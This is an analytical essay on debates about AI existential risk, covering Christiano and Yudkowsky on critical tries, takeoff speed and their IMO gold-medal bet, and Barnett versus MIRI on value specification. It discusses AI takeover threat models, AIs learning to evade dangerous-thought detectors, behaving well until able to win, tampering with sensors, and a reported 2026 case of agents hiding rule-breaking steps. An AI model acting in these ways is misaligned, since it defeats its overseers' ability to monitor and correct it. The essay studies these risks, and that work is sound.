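Carlsmith thinks people may be able to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one AI. But they might need other powerful AIs for that, and those AIs together might be able to take over. He thinks it would be much harder to avoid ever being at the mercy of a group of AIs. So a moderate who says there need not be a first critical try and a pessimist who says there must be one could both be right, if the moderate is thinking of a single AI and the pessimist is thinking of all of them together.

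One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay named three other things that people might call the first critical try: the whole project of handing safety research over to AIs, the first moment when those AIs could take over if they all conspired, and the superintelligence that they eventually build. The commenter thought most of the problem lay in the handover, but Yudkowsky's examples fit the other two better. Two people could therefore agree about the chances of success at every stage and still disagree about whether the first critical try is likely to go well.

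### Not easily, or not at all

Christiano also says that Yudkowsky moves too quickly from "nobody will solve this problem easily" to "nobody will solve it at all", and from "this technique doesn't immediately work" to "research on it won't help".

In a comment under Christiano's post, Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research, similarly accused Yudkowsky of equivocating between saying that alignment is hard and saying that people can't solve it in the time available. Marks based the comment on a private list he had made after reading *AGI Ruin*. His version of the charge is the fairer one, because Yudkowsky does not claim that alignment is impossible in principle.

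One of Yudkowsky's arguments about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI, illustrates the disagreement. Suppose developers build a detector for dangerous thoughts and train an AI until the detector finds none. Yudkowsky points out that the training will partly remove dangerous thoughts and partly teach the AI to have thoughts that the detector misses. Christiano replies that this is an objection to one way of using the tools, and that researchers can choose another, such as using the detector only to check the result after training. Showing that an approach is doomed requires showing that every version researchers could come up with in time would fail, not just the present one.

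Yudkowsky answers this alternative by saying that if developers found out that a moderately powerful AI was planning to kill them, they still wouldn't know how to build a stronger one that wasn't, and a less careful company might go ahead anyway. But Christiano's point applies to this answer too. Knowing what is wrong with an AI may help people fix it, even if it doesn't by itself tell them how, and the question is how much it would help.

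Yudkowsky also has a more general reason for moving from "not easily" to "not in time". Young scientists often start out optimistic and learn from repeated failure that the problem is much harder than they thought. If the first major failure kills everyone, no one will be able to learn this way. So he thinks people should assume now that they will run into unforeseen difficulties. He also thinks AI safety researchers mostly choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that another billion dollars would mostly produce noise.

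Christiano thinks this picture of research has little to do with how science has progressed. He adds that society has put very little effort into alignment so far. Yudkowsky cites MIRI's failure to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down. Christiano considers this weak evidence, because MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He thinks people mostly don't know how hard alignment is. It may be very hard, and they may fail even if it is easy.

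Once both men replace "not solved" with "not solved before someone builds an AI that could kill everyone", they are talking about the same thing, and they still disagree. But removing this ambiguity weakens Yudkowsky's case more than removing the one about experiments. Many of his 43 points describe flaws in existing ideas, which are good evidence that alignment is not easy but much weaker evidence that nobody will solve it in time. He needs his claims about how research goes to show that nobody will, and those are among the least developed in the list.

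### Will the lessons carry over?

The main disagreement left is about how far lessons from weaker AIs will apply to stronger ones. Yudkowsky's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A misaligned AI above some level of ability would kill everyone.
2. So people can only test their methods on AIs below that level.
3. AIs above that level will differ from the ones below it in ways that affect whether the methods work.
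4. People will not foresee and deal with enough of these differences in advance.
5. So the methods will probably fail the first time people's lives depend on them.

Christiano agrees that humans would have very little chance of staying in control if someone were running incredibly powerful unaligned AIs on a server farm, but he doesn't expect the danger to arise that way. He expects that before any AI can defeat humanity with nanotechnology, slightly weaker AIs will either have killed people in a more boring way or have greatly advanced human research. On his view, the level of ability an AI needs to kill everyone depends on what the rest of the world can do by then, and other AIs may have raised that level.

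Both sides can accept the second premise, because if an experiment fails and kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from it. Yudkowsky adds that developers can't train an AI to be safe by letting it do lethal things and penalising it afterwards.

Yudkowsky's best example of a difference between weak and strong AIs is that only a strong AI can have a real opportunity to overthrow its developers, so nobody can observe what a weak AI would do with one. Developers could fake an opportunity and train the AI not to take it, but he expects this to produce fixes that fail once the AI is smarter and thinks in new ways. In his 2026 essay, he compares this to testing whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. Even if the person hasn't changed, they can work out when stealing is worth it. A commenter added that engineers in other fields never face this problem,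 since a rocket doesn't try to work out whether it is being tested.

Christiano replies that developers will keep training AIs as they gradually become more intelligent, rather than jumping from weak AIs to strong ones, so each AI will be only a little different from one they have already studied. He also objects to the comparison with evolution, which Yudkowsky uses much as Soares does. He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can deliberately shape an AI, whereas nobody was directing evolution to make humans care about anything in particular. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably have stayed that way up to present levels of intelligence. The breeding might work far beyond that if the smartest friendly humans of each generation ran it carefully.

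Christiano claims that AIs just below the point at which a takeover becomes possible are good evidence about AIs just above it. He doesn't claim that gradual progress would remove that point, and it would not. His claim is plausible if AIs' behaviour changes smoothly as they become more able, but much less so if an AI behaves well only until it expects to win, since a small increase in ability could then cause a large change in behaviour. So his argument is strongest for ordinary faults and weakest for an AI that already has its own goals and is waiting for a chance to take over.

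Christiano and Yudkowsky engage each other most directly on deception. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine all the alignment problems of a superintelligence in the order they would naturally appear. One of them is that the AI starts behaving well just to fool its developers. If we know nothing about where this problem falls in the order, we might guess the middle, in which case about half of the problems would first appear after AIs had begun to hide things. Developers could try to produce those later problems early, but they would have to guess what the problems were, make them realistic and find solutions that still worked later.

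Christiano answers that people can study deception before it becomes dangerous. If they fail to solve it, they die whether or not they noticed the other problems, and if they succeed, they can study those problems next. So he thinks the order of the problems hardly affects the chance of success. This is a good reply as long as "solving deception" means being able to trust what they see in later AIs. If people have only made deception rarer in the AIs they can test, they may think they can see the remaining problems when they can't.

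Suppose a method has to survive ten differences between weak and strong AIs, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of breaking it. The method's chance of surviving them all is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If each difference has only a 2 percent chance of breaking it, that rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. These numbers are invented, and real differences would not be independent. But they show how two people could agree that experiments help, and even on what will change, and still reach opposite conclusions.

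### What a lost spacecraft can show

Yudkowsky supports his side with cases in which people had learned a great deal and still failed. NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992 at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, understood the physics and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but it could not fully reproduce eleven months in space. Yudkowsky says that developers understand the inside of their AIs much less than NASA understood space, and that the step from testable AIs to superintelligence is much larger than the step from a test chamber to a real flight.

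He answers people who take comfort in gradual progress with the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building in 1929. In 1940, German troops came through the Ardennes forest, where the defences were thin. They crossed the border one battalion after another, but France had no time to build a better line before the next battalion arrived.

These cases are good evidence against the view that experiments or gradual progress make failure unlikely, but much weaker evidence that failure is nearly certain. Another of Yudkowsky's examples, the Viking 1 lander, worked on Mars for six years before a faulty software update cut off contact. One commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one try in 1940, and its plan worked.

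In 2026, Marks said that the essay had not changed his mind. He accepts that there will be critical tries. He thinks each level of AI ability carries some chance of a catastrophe from which people can't recover, but that they can lower this chance substantially by preparing with weaker AIs. How much they can lower it depends on how long they have, how well they use the time and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones. He and at least one other commenter called this a disagreement about quantities, which the essay does nothing to settle. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that the essay was only meant to explain why people get one try, and that Yudkowsky explains elsewhere why he thinks they will fail it.

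Researchers could test part of this by measuring how well a method that worked on one generation of AIs works on the next. Repeated failures would give Christiano reason to worry, but if the method kept working, Yudkowsky could still say that none of those AIs had been in a position to take over. That reply is reasonable, but it means that good results can never count for much on his view, and he has to rely on arguments from theory and history that many people do not find strong enough to justify near-certainty.

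### Is it easier to check work than to produce it?

If AIs are to help with alignment, people will have to judge what they produce. Yudkowsky argues that nobody could safely check a plan powerful enough to save the world. If people could foresee everything a plan would do, he says, the AI that wrote it would have to be weaker than humans in that field. He compares people checking such a plan to someone in the thirteenth century who could study the design of an air conditioner for as long as they liked and still not understand why the air comes out cold. Christiano replies that checking is much, much easier than producing in virtually every field of research and development.

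Part of this dispute comes from two senses of the word "check". Checking₁ is confirming that something does what it should, and checking₂ is confirming that it does nothing else that matters. The person from the thirteenth century can check₁ the air conditioner by switching it on and feeling the air, but could not rule out that it also leaks a poisonous gas. Christiano's experience of research mostly supports the claim that checking₁ is easy, while Yudkowsky is worried about checking₂, especially when the AI may be trying to hide something.

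Christiano and Yudkowsky probably still disagree about how often people could manage checking₂, but less than their statements suggest. Commenters under Christiano's post mentioned Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before someone found the mistake, even though Kempe was not trying to deceive anyone. Christiano also says his research group has studied the possibility that an AI might tamper with its sensors in ways that people could not recognise even after a very long time.

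This is not a crux for Christiano either. He says that easy checking is not part of his central plan for alignment, and that there are many separate ways things could go well. If he changed his mind about easy checking, he would see one fewer way.

### Does anyone need a pivotal act?

Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AIs could reduce the danger without any single dramatic action, by speeding up alignment research, convincing people that the risk is real, and taking up the money, computing power and other opportunities that a dangerous AI would need to grow quickly. He adds that governments would see a company able to shut down everyone else's AI as a threat to their existence, and that Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond.

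Yudkowsky doesn't think anything this mild would work. In *AGI Ruin*, he says that an AI too weak to be dangerous won't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. A commenter on Christiano's post gave a reason to take this seriously. People might not trust even an aligned AI to guard nuclear weapons or break into other countries' computers, and laws might forbid it, but a rogue AI would have no such limits.

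If "pivotal act" can cover many measures taken by many groups over several years, Christiano wants one too. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suggests the term "AI defense system" instead, which leaves open what form the protection takes. With that term, Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree that something has to protect the world from dangerous AI. They would still disagree about how powerful an AI must be to help, and about whether governments and companies would let it do so.

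### Kosoy's review

Kosoy reviewed Christiano's post in December 2023 and traced most of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky to three questions: how suddenly AI will improve, whether methods like today's can align it, and what kinds of argument people should accept. Kosoy thinks the first underlies many of the other disagreements. His list does not include the charges of equivocation, which fits the view that they were a small part of the dispute.

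Kosoy leans towards Yudkowsky's side but sympathises with Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky makes too many confident claims with only vague arguments. But Kosoy thinks Christiano overlooks one of Yudkowsky's best points. If engineers forget something important when they design a rocket, it is much more likely to explode than to turn out unusually fuel-efficient. Similarly, if people don't understand AI well, the surprises will mostly be bad. This is a good reply to Christiano's view that we mostly don't know how hard alignment is, because not knowing is a reason to expect trouble. However, it does not justify a probability anything like 99.99 percent, since a rocket can survive many mistakes.

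Kosoy expects people to learn something from building more and more powerful AIs, but fears that they will not learn enough in time unless they stop building them. Kosoy thinks experiments are most valuable when people have a theory for working out what the results imply about other systems, and deep learning has no such theory yet.

The review also contained a version of the misunderstanding that Yudkowsky complained about in 2026. Kosoy divided the field into people who prefer to solve problems by experiment and those who prefer to do so on paper, and called Yudkowsky typical of the second group. Yudkowsky objected that he doesn't expect solutions on paper to work either. He thinks humanity should stop building more powerful AI and first find ways to make people more intelligent. Kosoy then amended the review to say that Yudkowsky was not a typical case.

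## Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano expects people to learn a lot from weaker AIs before a stronger one can kill them. How much they learn depends partly on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from having large effects on the world to being far beyond human ability. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives an example in its online textbook. When people find a trick that makes a language model ignore its safety rules, developers can block the trick in the next version. In a slow takeoff they could keep doing this. In a fast one they might have to find every trick in advance, because an AI could become too powerful to change before they fixed its flaws.

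Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about takeoff speed on Discord in September 2021, shortly after Yudkowsky's conversation with Ngo. Neither persuaded the other, so they looked for an observable outcome on which their predictions differed. They eventually bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025.

### Two senses of "slow"

Christiano calls takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Most people would instead expect a slow takeoff to last a long time. The research group AI Impacts cites a scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

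An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19). In 2021, Christiano put actual growth at 3 to 4 percent, or a doubling about every 20 years. So his slow takeoff starts with growth around five times faster than that and then speeds up further. Bostrom would call it moderate. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a similar forecast by Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Davidson thinks "slow" is the wrong word for such a takeoff.

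Progress can also become extremely fast without ever jumping. Christiano talked about AI research doubling in speed after 12 months, then after another 6, then after another 3. If that pattern continued, the total time would be

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months,

so research would become arbitrarily fast within two years. Something would break the pattern before then, but nothing in it is sudden.

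Yudkowsky's fast takeoff is much more abrupt. He expects the economy to grow by about 5 percent a year until everybody dies within seconds. He was willing to use Christiano's definition if an AI that consumed the solar system in a few days counted as the economy doubling within a year.

At least one of their disagreements was verbal. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impacts to come later. Christiano was counting back from the arrival of superintelligence and Yudkowsky was counting forward from 2021, so both could be right.

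Raemon complains in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that the word "slow" has made people on LessWrong argue past each other for years. Raemon weakly expects a "slow" takeoff to take less time than a "fast" one, because AI would start speeding up AI research earlier, and prefers to call them "smooth" and "sharp". One reader replied that "fast" had always meant a steep curve to them, so the original terms made sense.

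### What they disagree about

Yudkowsky and Christiano would still disagree if they stopped using the words "slow" and "fast". They disagree about whether, by the time an AI could take over, slightly weaker AIs will have been transforming the world for years.

Christiano expects AI to improve gradually, because people can nearly always build a worse version of something first. If an AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, he says, then an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have got there first. He accepts that abilities sometimes jump, as when DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, far surpassed earlier Go programs. But he attributes this to a large lab entering a field in which individual programmers had held the records. He expects companies to have spent trillions of dollars on AI before it becomes dangerous, and thinks such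 a lead will be harder to gain by then.

Yudkowsky replies that a small change in a technology can cause a huge change in its effects. The reaction in a nuclear reactor dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, but grows without limit if each is 1.001 times as large. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk and the second has grown by a factor of about 22,000. He expects similar thresholds in AI, where a system that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would wait, but one that could hide everything would act.

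He also doubts that the money will go to the projects that matter. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane with a tiny share of what the world was spending on transport. Similarly, companies could spend trillions on AI while a small project that few of them had noticed built the dangerous system.

### The search for a prediction

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept citing events such as AlphaGo as surprises for people like Christiano, without having predicted much himself. He offered to bet on almost anything. They considered several subjects:

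- **Codex**, OpenAI's coding model. Christiano guessed that its income would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he might bet on anything except that, but they found no good way to measure how jumpy an income is.
- **Economic growth.** Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10 percent in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky could win this bet only when the world ended.
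- **Nvidia**, the chipmaker. Christiano expected it to fall behind other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky had no forecast of his own, so a mistake would have counted against Christiano without counting in Yudkowsky's favour.
- **Machine translation.** Christiano guessed that it was worth about $100 million a year and would grow closer to twofold than tenfold annually. Yudkowsky thought large jumps in its use were possible, but was less sure that anyone would make much money from them.

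Yudkowsky explained why this was so difficult. He expects business as usual until the world suddenly ends, while Christiano expects smooth growth until that growth ends the world, so both predict the next few years by extending current trends and get similar answers. Yudkowsky also thinks regulation stops most new technology from making much difference to the economy, so he would not expect even a very capable AI to show up in the growth figures. Christiano accepted that their central disagreement might not lead them to different predictions early on, but said that in that case Yudkowsky should stop claiming that events had supported his view.

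### The terms

In November 2021, they finally found a disagreement about mathematics. The IMO sets six problems over two days, and contestants can often win gold without solving all of them. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records these forecasts for an AI built before the contest it enters:

| Result in at least one year from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
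| An AI wins gold within the human time limits | Under 8% | Over 16% |
| An AI solves the hardest problem | Under 4% | No forecast |

Yudkowsky did not raise his figure, so Christiano treated his own forecast for gold as exactly 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as exactly 16 percent. They bet only their credit as forecasters, not money. Christiano said that a bronze or silver medal would not surprise him and would earn Yudkowsky no credit.

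Both men thought an AI was unlikely to win gold. Christiano would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion, but they could not find one that would be settled before the end of the world.

### July 2025

According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold, although bettors on prediction markets had thought gold unlikely. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of the conditions, which were two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools or internet access. A commenter under the bet post reported that a prediction market on the bet had paid out for gold and that Christiano had confirmed the result, so Yudkowsky had won.

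Before the contest, Christiano explained how he would judge the bet on the page for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He noted that he and Yudkowsky might have meant different things. Christiano was forecasting what an AI built before the Olympiad could do, but Yudkowsky had once referred to an AI having the ability by the end of 2025. Christiano said he would have given a probability of 10 percent if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems at any time that year. The July results satisfied both versions, but if an AI had first reached gold that December, the two could have had a verbal dispute about who had won.

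Christiano also explained why his forecast had been so low. He had first thought gold by 2025 was out of the question. Within a week he became less sceptical, after looking at old problems and medal thresholds but without learning anything new about AI. He thought he had overestimated how hard his own field was, and that wanting to be consistent had kept his final number down. He also said that AI's progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so his view of AI had been too conservative as well.

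Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher who announced the result, had also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), he recalled predicting in 2021 that AI would score 30 percent on MATH, a much easier set of competition problems, by July 2025. He had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

### How much one bet is worth

Bayes' rule gives the effect of the result on someone who is unsure which of the two forecasters to trust. The odds in favour of Yudkowsky should be multiplied by the probability he gave to what happened, divided by the probability Christiano gave to it:

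new odds = old odds × 0.16 / 0.08 = old odds × 2.

A doubling of the odds is one bit of evidence. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have been multiplied by 0.84 / 0.92, or about 0.91, which is about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favour.

| Trust in Yudkowsky over Christiano before | After gold | If there had been no gold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 20% | 33% | 19% |
| 10% | 18% | 9% |

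Someone who started at 10 percent would need four independent results like this one before trusting Yudkowsky more than Christiano.

Even a factor of two is probably too large an update. One commenter suggested 1.05, because neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano replied that the bet was between a few hours of his thinking and a few hours of Yudkowsky's, and that others could reasonably change their minds very little.

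One commenter, who sided with Yudkowsky for different reasons, believed that most people working in deep learning would have put the chance of gold above Yudkowsky's 16 percent. Another commenter put it at 30 percent. Gold favours that forecast over Yudkowsky's by a factor of 0.30 / 0.16, or about 1.9, nearly as much as it favours Yudkowsky's over Christiano's. People could reach 30 percent just by thinking that language models were improving quickly, without believing in any of Yudkowsky's thresholds.

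### Soon or suddenly

Christiano said in advance that gold might raise his probability of a hard (sharp) takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. Together with his 8 percent chance of gold, this implies how likely he thought gold was in each case:

- P(gold | hard takeoff) = 0.5 × 0.08 / 0.3 ≈ 13 percent
- P(gold | no hard takeoff) = 0.5 × 0.08 / 0.7 ≈ 6 percent

Christiano considered a gold medal a little over twice as likely if takeoff was going to be hard, so the result would be evidence about takeoff speed but far from a crux. He also noted that companies had invested little in AI that proves theorems, and that there was hardly any trend to extend. His argument for smooth progress is about crowded, well-funded fields, so a jump in a neglected one would not contradict it.

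It isn't clear that there was a jump. Google had scored 28 points in 2024, with a more specialised system and more time, so it gained seven points in a year, the value of one problem. *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, by the research group Epoch AI, points out that models available before the 2025 contest had done fairly well on its problems. In the best of four attempts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one problem of medium difficulty and earned substantial partial credit on two easier ones. Epoch AI concluded that Google's gold medal mostly realised potential that its models already had.

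The bet therefore showed that AI improved sooner than Christiano expected, but he and Yudkowsky had been arguing about whether it would improve suddenly. Someone who expected fast, smooth progress could have bet on gold and still agreed with Christiano about takeoff. The Codex proposal was closer to the real disagreement because it concerned the size of the jumps. After the result, one commenter admitted losing track of which views had led to the bet.

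Yudkowsky's pessimism does not depend on takeoff speed either. In 2021, he considered a world where AGI arrives through many small innovations, with dozens of companies competing and no secrets between them, and said he still expected everybody to die. The bet's result could matter more to someone with a moderate view of the risk. Suppose they put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent if takeoff is sharp and 10 percent if it is smooth. If an AI winning gold raises their probability of a sharp takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, as Christiano said it might for him, their overall chance of catastrophe rises from 22 to 30 percent.

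Christiano's own test is still undecided because the world economy has not yet doubled within a four-year period. If it does so before it doubles within a single year, Christiano will have been right about takeoff. Yudkowsky can win only if AI transforms or destroys the world before the four-year doubling, which would leave little time for anyone to act on the result.

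## Barnett and MIRI, 2023: whether language models solved part of the problem

The Olympiad bet had written terms, so Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree on who had won. Pessimists had made most of their older claims about alignment without such terms, and when language models improved, people disagreed about what those claims had been.

In 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that usually did what its users meant and gave sensible answers to everyday moral questions. That October, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI's leaders should now think alignment is easier than they used to. Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, each replied that Barnett had misunderstood MIRI's earlier claims, and he answered that they had misunderstood him.

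### Barnett's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. MIRI used to say that two things would be hard: stating a goal that captures what people value, and getting an AI to care about that goal.
2. Stating the goal, which Barnett calls value identification, means having a function that takes any outcome and reports how good it is. He thinks it only has to match an ordinary person's judgement.
3. GPT-4 comes close to providing this function, because people can describe an outcome, ask whether it is good and usually get a reasonable answer.
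4. So one of the two difficulties is smaller than MIRI thought, and MIRI should say so.

The second step is about whether people can use an AI as a function, not whether it understands human values. An AI that understood them perfectly couldn't be used this way if it lied about them or said nothing. Barnett wrote that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to lack this understanding, and that people who say otherwise are attacking a straw man.

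Barnett did not argue that alignment is easy either. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he said in the comments that getting an AI to care about the right goal was still unsolved. He thought a complete solution would require at least being able to work out what goes on inside the AI. Bensinger nonetheless took him to be saying that GPT-4 is a reason to be a lot more optimistic about alignment. Barnett does have a separate reason to worry less than MIRI, though his argument about GPT-4 does not depend on it. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects even unaligned AIs to pursue their goals mostly by seeking legal rights, working and trading, rather than by overthrowing anyone.

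### MIRI's reply

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of human values matters because the more complicated the thing developers have to get into an AI's preferences, the more can go wrong. Getting the same thing into the AI's predictions is much easier and does not solve that problem. He compared GPT-4's moral answers to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might need them, but having them is no reason to expect that anyone will build it.

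Soares said much the same, and recalled guessing that more than 80 percent of the problem is being able to aim an AI at any chosen target. He also remembered telling researchers from an AI company, in late 2021 or early 2022, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions, so GPT-4's answers had not surprised him. One commenter pointed out that GPT-3 was already available by then, so this prediction is weak evidence of what Soares had expected in 2016.

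Barnett complained that all three had answered a claim he had explicitly rejected. Bensinger later said he understood better why Barnett distinguished a usable function from mere understanding, but he did not think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of alignment.

The wording caused misunderstandings throughout. Commenting on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Lauro Langosco summarized Barnett as attributing to MIRI the view that an AI "wouldn't understand human values and also not lie to us". Another commenter objected that Barnett had never said MIRI expected AI not to understand human values. Langosco explained that he had meant "wouldn't" to apply to the whole phrase, so that MIRI doubted an AI would both understand human values and not lie to us. A year later, Barnett said he had been careless with his language and should have expected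 people to misread him.

The participants were arguing at once about three questions that call for different evidence: what MIRI's old texts meant, whether understanding values and caring about them are separate problems, and how much a good judge of values helps make an AI care about them.

### What the old texts meant

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a genie that is asked to get your mother out of a burning building and does it by throwing her out. "You failed to ask for what you really wanted", he wrote. Barnett reads the essay as saying that it is hard to put everything you want into a wish. Yudkowsky says it was about how much would have to go into an AI's preferences.

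Soares gave a talk in 2017 about the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty is that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cares about. Barnett thinks the example is plainly about stating the goal. Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's write-ups of it, says it illustrated a gap in the theory of rational agents, namely that nobody could write down a formal description of a powerful AI that would reliably fill a bucket without doing anything drastic.

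Barnett also quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". Bensinger answers that the surrounding text describes a different task, in which programmers would have to find the part of an AI that represents a person's preferences and make it the AI's own goal. The connection would have to survive changes in how the AI represents the world. Soares's example is an AI meant to make diamonds, which it identifies by looking for carbon atoms. If it learns nuclear physics and starts to represent the world as protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find any carbon atoms, and its goal would then give it almost no reason to prefer one outcome to another. The paper's abstract supports MIRI more directly, because Soares warns there that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily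 act as intended".

Barnett's best evidence is an Arbital page that calls for a function from a complete physical description of the universe to "our true intended notion of value". The page, which Barnett assumes Yudkowsky wrote, says that having such a function "probably solves the whole problem". But the function would have to be far better than an ordinary person's judgement, so GPT-4 would not meet the page's standard even if it met Barnett's.

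One commenter thought the two sides were using "human values" in different senses. Let values₁ be what people say they value when asked, and values₂ what they would conclude after long ideal reflection. GPT-4 can report values₁, but working out values₂ might take as much new thinking as a scientific discovery. Barnett agreed that a superintelligence with full control of the future would need values₂. But he replied that Yudkowsky had recommended first building a more limited AI for a single task, and that, according to Arbital, even a task such as curing cancer without killing the patients was difficult to describe.

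An outsider's account from before GPT-4 supports Barnett's case. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the blogger Scott Alexander explained MIRI's doubts about a plan from Stuart Russell's research centre, in which an AI would infer what people want from how they behave. MIRI doubted first that anyone knew how to do this at all, and second that anyone would know how to do it correctly. Researchers had used the method to find a few numbers in a model of helicopter flight by watching a skilled pilot, a much simpler task than learning what humanity wants.

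Authors usually know what they meant, but after fifteen years they may remember their old views as closer to their present ones than they were. Bensinger vouched for Yudkowsky and Soares after working with them for ten years. One reader answered that someone who read Yudkowsky's essays in 2024 might remember them better than someone who read them in 2008. MIRI's writing from before language models became good is better evidence than these memories. It supports both MIRI's claim that it always separated understanding from caring and Barnett's claim that MIRI treated stating the goal as a difficulty of its own. It leaves unclear how hard MIRI thought stating the goal would be.

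This question is about the use of words, but it is not a verbal dispute in Chalmers's sense. Both sides use "meant" in the same way and disagree about a historical fact. If they stop using "value identification" and "specify", they can ask which predictions MIRI made:

| What MIRI might have claimed | How it stands |
|---|---|
| Even a superintelligence would not understand human values | Barnett and MIRI agree that MIRI never claimed this |
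| AI would not handle language as well as GPT-4 until shortly before it became superintelligent | Bensinger accepts that he and Yudkowsky did not expect it so early |
| A program that judges outcomes as well as an ordinary person would solve much of the problem | Barnett thinks the old texts imply this, and MIRI denies it |
| It would be hard to make an AI care about the right goal | GPT-4 provides little evidence either way |

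The answers affect how much people should trust the pessimists' other predictions. In 2010, Yudkowsky wrote "well said" when somebody claimed that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Barnett guesses that MIRI expected stating a goal to be hard partly because it thought AI would understand language too late to help. A mistake about the order in which abilities arrive is relevant, because Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about that kind of question in 2021, but it is different from a mistake about how hard it is to make an AI care. Barnett thinks MIRI's present arguments matter far more than its old ones.

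### Understanding and caring

Barnett and MIRI agree that an AI could understand human values without caring about them. A commenter on MIRI's side explained why caring might be harder to produce. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because a flaw in its reasoning about biology will probably also affect its reasoning about economics. But an AI that does not care about human welfare can be just as good at astrophysics as one that does.

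Another commenter replied that training can also correct an AI, because developers can penalise bad behaviour in as many examples as they like. The first commenter answered with the example of an AI that is supposed to make diamonds but has come to want only to calculate the digits of pi. If it realises that making diamonds for now will serve its real goal, it will behave like the AI its developers wanted, and they will have no bad behaviour to penalise. This reply is strong if the AI already plans that far ahead, but weaker if penalties can shape what the AI wants before it learns to plan.

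Others asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have any of its own. Vojta Kovarik, who shares much of MIRI's view, thought current models do care about people's preferences, and that the problem had always been making powerful AIs care robustly. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could build models that, even without extra filters, nobody could trick into breaking their safety rules.

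His comment suggests two senses of "care". Caring₁ means acting on good values in situations people have tested, and caring₂ means continuing to do so when the AI is far more capable and could get away with acting otherwise. Barnett's observation that GPT-4 does what people mean is evidence of caring₁, while MIRI is worried about caring₂. They can both be right, but they still need to find out how much evidence caring₁ provides for caring₂.

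Even caring₁ is incomplete in more recent models. Hubinger says in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the main failure of this kind in practice has been misaligned personas, in which a model takes on a badly behaved character. The same model could presumably still answer moral questions well in its usual character, so one system can judge well and still act badly. In the 2026 experiment with automated alignment researchers, some of the agents hid steps that broke the rules, though a model like the one they ran on would almost certainly label this dishonest if asked. More encouragingly, Hubinger reports that training models only to predict text has so far produced predictors rather than agents with their own aims, and he has lowered his estimate of the risk from such training from 5–10 percent to 1–5 percent.

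### What a good judge of values is worth

Suppose everyone accepts Barnett's reading of the old texts and agrees on what "care" means. They can still disagree about how much it helps to have an AI that judges outcomes well. If success requires both a well-stated goal and an AI that pursues it, then

P(success) = P(goal is well stated) × P(AI pursues it, given that it is well stated).

A hypothetical pessimist might once have put these two probabilities at 0.5 and 0.05, for an overall chance of 2.5 percent. If she raises the first to 0.9 because of GPT-4, the overall chance rises only to 4.5 percent. But if she also raises the second to 0.3, because a good judge would help developers make the AI pursue the goal, the overall chance becomes 27 percent. Most of the effect of Barnett's argument therefore depends on whether a good judge raises the second probability, and he did not claim to have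 shown that it does.

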